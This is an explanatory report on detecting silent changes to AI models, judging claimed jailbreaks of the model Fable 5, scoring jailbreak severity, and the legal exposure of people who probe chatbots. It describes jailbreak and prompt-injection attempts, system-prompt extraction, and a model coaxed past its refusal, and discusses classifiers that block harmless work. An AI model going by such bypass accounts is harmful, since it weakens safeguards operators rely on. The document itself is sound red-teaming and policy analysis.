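A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), works without log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts at which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a tie it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. A very slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

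In a two-way tie, 50 saved answers will almost certainly include both tokens. Three identical new answers could mean the tie has gone, but an unchanged model would also produce them a quarter of the time. With ten new answers, the chance of a false alarm from one prompt falls to about 0.2%. To keep costs down, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues took three answers to each of five prompts and combined the results. On altered open models, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

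Daily checks of 53 live services over 23 days found eight shifts that lasted at least four days, the minimum for a shift to count. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, dated 29 January 2026, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Customers who read the changelog could have known about the switch, but those who relied on the model name in their code would have kept requesting the old model and receiving the new one.

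## Weighing a claimed jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Anyone weighing a claimed jailbreak has to decide whether the system is dangerous, which a tester doesn't need to do to show that a system has changed. The evidence is usually a screenshot of alarming text, but the text may be wrong, easy to find in a library, or produced by a different model.

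It helps to ask four questions separately:

1. Did the safeguarded model produce the output?
2. Is the output correct?
3. Does it add to what is freely available?
4. Does the method repeat across tasks?

A claim can pass one and fail the next, and people who argue over whether something "is a jailbreak" are often answering different questions.

### What it takes to answer them

Products that switch between models make it hard to tell which model wrote an answer. The Claude app does this when a filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5. It labels a switched answer with the model that wrote it, according to an Anthropic statement that Constellation Research quotes, but a cropped screenshot can omit the label. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 flagged science questions and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through tasks. The switch was recorded in a separate log entry, not in the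 response, so the professional evaluators looked separately at the tasks Fable 5 had answered alone.

A prober who saves the full log has much better evidence than one who saves only a screenshot. The company can also check its own records, but it may not keep them for long. Anthropic, for example, keeps business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and then deletes almost all of it, so a dispute about which model answered may become impossible to settle after that.

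Correctness is harder for the public to judge. Models write confident instructions that don't work, and long procedures give them many chances to go wrong. If a procedure has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. A programmer can check a claimed software flaw against the code, but nobody should check a claimed weapon recipe by trying it, so a specialist should judge it in private. Posting more of the output doesn't help ordinary readers judge it, and if the output is correct, it may help someone make the weapon.

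To find out whether an output adds anything, a tester needs to compare it with what search engines, textbooks and older models provide. The older models should get the same task and the same number of tries. Even a real gain in capability may pose little threat. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives historical examples of capabilities that security researchers studied at length but that never became practical threats. It argues for also considering attackers' circumstances and the likely impact.

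The most worrying kind of jailbreak is universal. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) uses the term for jailbreaks that consistently get through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests. Screenshots on three subjects are weak evidence of this, because they could be the best three of 300 attempts, each with different wording. Better evidence would come from testing one fixed technique on a list of tasks chosen in advance and counting the failures. A prober can publish the counts without revealing the technique.

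### Fable 5 before its launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The model was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the public version depended heavily on its filters.

Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. It also reported that other outside organisations had not found one that worked on long tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first attempt. It also said that one partner had tested Fable 5 with harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and that the model complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

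These are good results, but the public can do far more than a thousand hours of testing in a day. If every hour of testing had the same independent chance of success, zero successes in 1,000 hours would still be compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. At that rate, ten thousand people trying for an hour each would succeed about 30 times. Most of them would be less skilled than the bounty's testers, so the number would probably be lower, but the test can't rule out a success in the first week.

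Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Finding a jailbreak therefore wouldn't contradict the company. A critic would have to show that the jailbreak took little effort or unlocked something serious.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

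Shortly after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker "Pliny the Liberator" announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method involving several AI agents and posted screenshots on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The partner's test of single messages would not have covered a method like this.

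Pliny also posted what was supposed to be Fable 5's system prompt. Readers could check it like any other leaked prompt, but it wouldn't show that a safeguard had failed, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. On the first of the four questions, it said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, but it didn't say what had. Opus 4.8 is an obvious candidate, since it takes over when a filter flags a request. If Opus 4.8 produced them, the screenshots would show the safeguard working as designed. Those outputs could also have come from another model in Pliny's set-up. On the third question, Anthropic said that the outputs from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources.

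The company can check both points, but outsiders mostly can't. Anthropic didn't publish a list matching screenshots to models, and Pliny's screenshots aren't enough to settle the matter. Anthropic's technical argument is easier to assess. Anthropic says Pliny coaxed the model into continuing after it had declined, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. The distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound, so a harmless answer obtained after a refusal is weak evidence of whether the classifiers would stop a dangerous one.

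Anthropic added that a review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. How reassuring that is depends on the review's methods. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that a newer check at Anthropic has since June revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods missed.

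Part of the dispute was over what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By 30 June it was using a broader definition and wrote that the "jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far" were minor. The broader definition is more useful because it lets people argue about how serious a jailbreak is instead of whether it counts as one.

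### The report that led to export controls

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension to a report by researchers at Amazon, although many people connected the suspension with Pliny. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government acted after learning of the report.

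The two claims appear to be separate. They came from different people, and Pliny's covered chemistry and explosives while Amazon's was about software. Anthropic describes the Amazon method only in outline, so outsiders can't rule out overlap in technique. Still, nothing published suggests that the government acted on Pliny's post. The timing made the two claims easy to confuse. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) presented the bypass as fact, and a commenter credited Pliny.

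Amazon's claim is much stronger on the first question, because Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 produced the output. Anthropic also doesn't dispute that the vulnerabilities were real. Its defence rests on the third question. Many of the less capable models that Anthropic tested on the same problems, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

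If that is right, an attacker gained nothing from those outputs. But finding a flaw is easier when the tester already knows it is there, and Anthropic doesn't say how much guidance the other models got or how many attempts they needed. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report. A technique that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that no other model can, and retesting the easy ones wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic says the technique gave access to one kind of behaviour and exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but outsiders have no published test results to check this against.

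### The safety margin

Anthropic says Fable 5 blocked such ordinary work because the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose that 10,000 requests about computer security include 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a narrow margin might block 90 of the harmful requests and 99 (1%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it might block 99 of the harmful requests and 495 (5%) of the harmless ones. The wide margin lets through one harmful request instead of ten, but it raises the share of blocked requests that are harmless from 52% to 83%.

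A prober who gets past a block on Fable 5 may well have reached something harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

The company decides where the margin ends, which gives it a convenient answer to any critic. In early July, however, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't stop, and outsiders can hold it to that. The list has four categories:

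- prohibited uses, such as ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
- benign use, such as debugging

The classifiers should block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large part of the third, which mostly lies in the safety margin.

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the third category, if Anthropic's comparison is right. The exploit is harder to classify, because Anthropic calls the whole episode routine defensive work but lists exploit development as a high-risk use, and says elsewhere on the same page that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Defenders do write small demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, so the company has a case. But that case depends on the demonstration being easy for other models to produce, not on Fable 5 being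 meant to do this kind of work.

### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

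Anthropic didn't publish the number of trials behind the 99%. A tester would need about 300 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that the true rate was at least that high. The figure also describes single attempts. If one in 100 gets through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, although repeated attempts are easier for Anthropic's other monitoring to detect. Most importantly, the figure applies to one specific technique and doesn't show how well a new one would work.

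Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government experts thought highly of the same safeguards whose reported failure had led the government to act. Poireault's account also relies on Anthropic's statement, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

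An independent test later in July is more informative. FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for their developers before release, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But passing one test doesn't make a model secure. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

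A story also spread on social media that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 again on 2 July, but it appears to be false. Anthropic's announcement records the model's return on 1 July and no later suspension. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that the model was available worldwide. On 18 July Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, reported that Anthropic was about to include it in more subscriptions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, is now on sale. The confusion may have come from Anthropic's launch page, which still shows the June suspension notice below the notice of the model's return, so a screenshot of the lower notice alone would look like a new announcement.

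### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

When the government acted on 12 June, it and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
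|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attacker who knows the technique still needs | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
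| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or nearly as easy to find |

Accuracy affects the capability gain score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only five are real, an attacker needs an expert to pick out the five, so the score drops.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and a table converts the total into a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding makes sense on such a scale because it amounts to multiplying the dangers. If one point stood for a threefold increase in danger, two points would stand for a ninefold increase. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing is then harmless however easy or famous it is, because anything multiplied by zero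 is zero. With ordinary addition, the other scores would still count towards the total, so the draft has a special rule that a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and the finding gets CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the computed level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another. They might also raise it when a narrow, unreliable technique gets a low total even though its one success revealed an unknown critical flaw in very widely used software. This rule lets assessors correct for such cases without letting a company argue an embarrassing score down afterwards.

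Anthropic's appendix illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool could. In a third, a present-day model finds it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding drops to CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing. A severity level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, because without them two people can correctly report different levels for the same behaviour.

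### Who sets the score, and what publication does to it

The floor offers less protection than it seems to, because the company also assigns the scores that go into it. The first and most important judgement is whether weaker models could do the same thing. If Anthropic decides they could, capability gain is zero and the other axes are not considered. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would probably have scored zero and been treated as an informational report, even though the technique had led to an 18-day suspension.

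Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but argue that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to boast that their models withstand outside testing. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to reports but then dispute their severity. The two propose public scoring rules detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include these decisions. Appeals would be most valuable in disputes over capability gain, where the expert could repeat the comparison with other models.

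A shared scale for grading jailbreaks would let outsiders compare companies, though companies would still have a conflict of interest if they graded jailbreaks of their own systems. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a scale based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

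Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity of jailbreaks in another company's model. If a rival model that anyone can jailbreak for $300 counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same help scores zero because it adds nothing to an attacker's options. That score is a poor measure of how well Fable 5's safeguards work, though it may accurately measure the extra danger. To judge the safeguards, a report should separately record whether the system blocked what its operator said it would block.

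Discoverability is a particular problem for public probing. If two people find the same technique, and one tells Anthropic in confidence while the other posts it, the confidential finding scores 0 for discoverability and the public one gets the maximum, so publication alone can move a jailbreak up a level. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, since more people can use a technique they can look up. But it lets a company say that a prober made the problem worse, and a flaw the company hasn't fixed can keep a low score for as long as its finder stays quiet. The low score is also justified only if nobody else has found the technique.

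Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in the scoring systems for ordinary software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, and a separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon. Anthropic's draft combines both kinds of information in one score. Reporting that score with and without discoverability would show how much of it comes from the model's behaviour and how much from the publicity.

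A prober can also withhold the method and publish only the date, the model label, the kind of task, and the number of attempts and successes. This gives attackers little to work with, but readers can't repeat the test and have to trust the prober. An independent tester could receive the technique privately, run it on tasks the prober didn't choose, and publish only the success rate.

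## What terms of service and the law allow

The large AI companies' terms of service generally prohibit getting around their safeguards, whatever the motive. A user who finds a jailbreak and tells only the company may therefore still have broken its terms. For most users who probe these systems, the realistic penalty is a closed account, although companies' talk of "hacking" can make prosecution seem more likely than it is.

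### From a closed account to a criminal charge

A company can close an account without going to court. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let it suspend anyone it determines has broken its rules or could cause harm, though the user can appeal to its support team. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok, let it do the same "without notice" and at its "sole discretion". Google promises in its *Terms of Service* (2026) to give notice and reasons where reasonably possible, but it can delete a user's whole Google Account, which may hold years of email and photographs.

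A contract claim goes to a court or an arbitrator, who acts as a private judge. The company has to show that the user accepted the terms and broke them, and usually that the breach cost it money. US contract law mostly compensates for losses rather than punishing the breach, so a company would recover little from someone who asked its chatbot fifty strange questions. It might prefer an injunction, an order to stop. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration but let the company go straight to court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse".

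A company can also sue under a statute, such as a law on hacking or trade secrets. Statutes apply even to people who never accepted the terms, and some of them allow damages without proof of loss. Only the government can prosecute. It has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but a conviction can mean prison.

Users may also have agreed to an indemnity, a promise to cover costs the company incurs because of their conduct. OpenAI and Google require this only from businesses and organisations, and only for third-party claims. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require every user to cover losses, including lawyers' fees, from an actual or alleged breach, and don't limit this to third-party claims. SpaceXSI requires the same of every user outside Europe. Both companies limit the requirement to what the law permits, and a court might not enforce it in full against a consumer.

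### What the terms prohibit

The table sets out the consumer terms already mentioned, along with SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) for Grok. Two of these documents refer to prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that overrides its instructions.

| Company and effective date | Reverse engineering | Bypassing safeguards | Automated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | No attempt to "discover the source code or underlying components" | No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically" |
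| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | No attempt to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" | No "automated or non-human means", except with a developer's key or other explicit permission |
| Google, 30 July 2026 | None "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information" | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside its own testing programmes | No automated access that its web pages' instructions to bots forbid |
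| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | No attempt to "obtain the source code" of its systems or models | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection"; safeguards off limits without official red team status or written consent | No "using bots to access" the service |

All four companies limit their bans on reverse engineering where the law protects the practice. Meta's *Platform Terms* also forbid developers who build on its platform to "reverse engineer" it, but these terms don't apply to people chatting with Meta AI. Grok has two sets of rules because people who use it inside the social network X accept X's terms instead. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms added jailbreaking and "prompt engineering, or injection" to their list of misuses that bypass the service's controls.

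None of these clauses defines "adversarial prompting". No sensible definition would cover a matched pair of harmless requests, such as those about the school election and the school picnic. A request for the system prompt might count, depending on how the user asks and who is judging.

Anthropic has a much wider clause, which forbids conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to a detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause could cover almost any successful probe, because a true and embarrassing finding harms a company's reputation. The clause does not exempt research or journalism.

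Exceptions for research exist elsewhere, but they are vague. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". It adds that Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, but doesn't explain how to get one. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* let people get around safeguards with the company's "official blessing". The current version requires written consent.

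*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It concluded that research on breaching guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance". This is generally right, but it leaves out Google's discretionary exception and xAI's approval of such research. The paper also found that Google's rules were spread over several documents, which could make it hard for a researcher to tell which ones applied.

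Companies tolerate a good deal of probing, but that doesn't mean they have given permission for it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all state that they keep the right to enforce a rule after letting someone break it. The terms also change, so a prober should save the version in force on the day of the test with the results.

### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. For years, prosecutors and some courts applied the second part to people who were allowed to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime.

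The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He had a valid login, but department policy forbade the search. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use this database, so his purpose did not matter. The Court warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

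Someone with a ChatGPT account who types a question and reads the answer seems to have authorized access under the *Van Buren* test. But a footnote in *Van Buren* left open whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can. A company could also argue that a safety filter is a technical barrier, or that a hidden system prompt is an area closed to users. The user could reply that they never logged in anywhere else, and that the company's own system determined what to send back. The user's argument seems better, although *Van Buren* was about a database and doesn't settle the question.

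A prober who opens a new account after a ban takes a larger legal risk than one who has only broken the terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. SpaceXSI expressly bars anyone it has previously removed. A ban notice also makes it easier to prove what the person knew. Prosecutors must be ready to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

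Companies can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count toward that figure, so a large company might reach it quickly. It would still have to prove unauthorized access.

### The Justice Department's good-faith policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition, quoted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), requires the researcher to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", to work in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use the results mainly to promote security or safety. Under the same policy, breaking an access rule in a website's terms isn't enough by itself for a federal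 charge.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, had asked the department how this applied to AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) that the policy had brought a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had an interest in pointing out this gap because it was launching its own framework to fill it.

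The definition still supports Cohen's point. Neither the people who tested Twitter's cropping for racial bias nor the users who noticed GPT-4o's flattery were looking for a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the definition to cover any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy disallows, and the Justice Department hasn't adopted their version.

However, the gap may matter less than it seems. Someone who studies bias by asking a chatbot ordinary questions probably commits no crime after *Van Buren* and so needs no promise of leniency. The promise matters more to a tester who reaches something that ordinary users can't, such as another person's conversation or an unprotected server. Even then, it binds only federal prosecutors, so states can still prosecute and companies can still sue. A later administration can also withdraw it.

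### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of copy protection on films and software. The program behind a chatbot is also a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that getting past its protections might break the law even if they copied nothing.

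Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls. The existing exemption for security research covers only devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or other people's computers with the owner's permission. A chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the exemption doesn't cover users who probe it without the company's permission.

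In the round that began in 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted to extend it to the trustworthiness of AI more generally. The Justice Department's computer crime section backed protection for good-faith research on harmful AI outputs. The Copyright Office accepted that such research was important but recommended against the exemption in October 2024. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, including accounts and terms of service, rather than from section 1201.

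The refusal left researchers without formal protection, but its reasoning helps them because it suggests that section 1201 isn't the main obstacle to ordinary probing. Getting a model to answer a question probably doesn't give anyone "access" to the copyrighted program, which stays on the server. Breaking encryption to read the model's files would be a much clearer violation.

The current exemptions run until October 2027. If the next round follows the last one's timetable, it opened in mid-2026, and a decision is due when the current exemptions expire. Someone testing a chatbot at the end of 2026 therefore has no AI research exemption and shouldn't expect one until about October 2027.

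### Asking a chatbot for its prompt

A user who asks a chatbot for its system prompt runs different risks with different companies. Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts, so it would have trouble arguing that the request did harm. OpenAI could argue that a hidden prompt is one of the "underlying components" that users may not try to discover. Google would have to show that the user was after proprietary information. A company could close the account on any of these grounds, and it could detect the request even if the user published nothing. Google, for example, uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse such as prompt injection, according to its support page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

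The statute that most plausibly protects a system prompt is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016). It covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A long prompt that took a team months to refine might qualify. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt may be a weak protective step, since companies know that such instructions often fail. It is also hard to claim that a prompt is secret after it has been on GitHub for a month.

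The law also requires "improper means", which include theft and misrepresentation but expressly exclude reverse engineering. It is disputed whether a contract that bans reverse engineering changes this. A user who opens an ordinary account and asks a direct question has a good defence, but lying about their identity to get access would weaken it.

In February 2025 the medical search company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, over this kind of extraction. It alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a medical professional and used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. It brought claims under contract law, trade secret law, the CFAA and section 1201. A company may allege all of these, but a court does not have to accept them. The case was also a dispute between commercial rivals over the use of a prompt in a competing product, which is very different from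 a user posting a chatbot's instructions to show that they are unfair.

### Running 10,000 automated queries

A serious test can easily take ten thousand queries or more. For example, checking nine chatbots for a rise in refusals from 12% to 18% takes 9,900 queries, with about 550 runs of each chatbot on each of two dates. Typing that many by hand would be tedious, but most of the consumer terms forbid scripts.

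The companies allow automation through their developer interfaces (APIs). Anthropic exempts access with a developer's key from its ban on automated access, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit extracting data "other than as permitted through the APIs". OpenAI's *Services Agreement* still prohibits developers from evading limits on the number of requests. Someone who pays for 10,000 harmless requests and stays within the limits probably breaks none of the rules on automated use.

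The terms allow automated testing mainly through the developer interface, which often lacks the app's system prompt, router and filters. Tests run there would have missed the spring 2026 problems with Claude Code. To test the app within the rules, a prober needs written permission or many volunteers typing by hand.

Using a script in the app anyway would clearly breach the contract with most of these companies but probably wouldn't be a crime. A dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a data company that used bots to copy public profiles, illustrates the difference. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the copying probably didn't violate the CFAA. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. The profiles were open to anyone, whereas most chatbots require an account for full features, so the contract ruling applies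 to probers more directly than the CFAA ruling does.

Scale can also affect a trade secret claim. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), another appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote there. Under this reasoning, a rival that used 10,000 queries to copy how a product works would be more exposed to a claim than a researcher who published refusal rates.

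In court, OpenAI has described heavy testing of its products as hacking. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023, citing examples of OpenAI's models reproducing articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI responded that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that producing those examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

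OpenAI accused the Times of hacking in a motion to dismiss parts of the copyright case, but the motion didn't ask the court to hold the newspaper liable under the CFAA. Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed in April 2025 and made no finding that the Times had hacked anything, so the episode sets no precedent for treating persistent prompting as a crime. OpenAI did have a fair point that an output that appears only after thousands of tries with unusual prompts shows what the model can produce, but not what ordinary readers are likely to see.

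### Publishing a working jailbreak

Someone who publishes a technique that others can copy for getting past a safeguard commits a further breach. Anthropic forbids users to help others use its services in prohibited ways, and SpaceXSI has a similar rule. Of these three probers, the one who publishes is therefore the most likely to lose an account.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't forbid writing about a weakness, and the First Amendment protects most publication. A prosecutor who charged the writer with aiding someone else's crime would generally have to show that the writer meant to help with it. Intent is hard to prove against a researcher who describes a flaw in general terms, and easier to prove against someone who sells the technique to people planning attacks.

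Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools for circumvention, and the exemptions granted every three years don't lift that ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, and rejected its free speech defence. That program gave people access to existing films, whereas a jailbreak usually gets the model to write a new answer, so a company invoking the ban would have to explain which copyrighted work the jailbreak gave people access to.

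The Justice Department's policy is less reassuring for people who publish a working technique than for those who test privately, because publishing before the company has had a chance to fix the problem is hard to describe as conduct designed to avoid harm. Johnson reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing. A prober who has coordinated with the company has much better evidence of good faith.

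Some outputs are illegal even when the user is testing a system in good faith. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, since US law bans producing or possessing them and has no general exception for testers. Someone who suspects that a system will generate them should report the suspicion without trying to confirm it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European users face the same prohibitions under more lenient terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* repeat the bans on reverse engineering, automated extraction and bypassing safety measures. SpaceXSI drops the indemnity for European consumers and replaces Texas law with Irish law, while preserving the consumer protections of the user's own country. It also needs a "reasonable and valid basis" to suspend a European account, whereas elsewhere it reserves the right to suspend accounts for no reason if the law permits.

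The EU's Software Directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, and it overrides contract terms that forbid this. UK copyright law has the same rule. This rule should help someone who examines a program installed on their own computer, such as Claude Code. It less clearly helps someone who tests a chatbot, because the user never has a copy. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive looks more useful, since it treats observing or testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to learn a trade secret.

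EU countries must make it a crime to access a computer system without right by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor, and each country can go further. The UK's Computer Misuse Act (1990) covers any access that the person knows is unauthorised, even if they breach no security measure. As enacted, it has no defence for good-faith research, though the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. A British prober whose account a company has closed therefore has at least as much reason as an American not to use the company's system again.

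The EU requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers access to data, but in January 2026 Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear whether this requirement covered language models.

### Ten state bills without a safe harbor

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by the advocacy project Disclose.io, covers ten bills in seven US states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbor for good-faith research.

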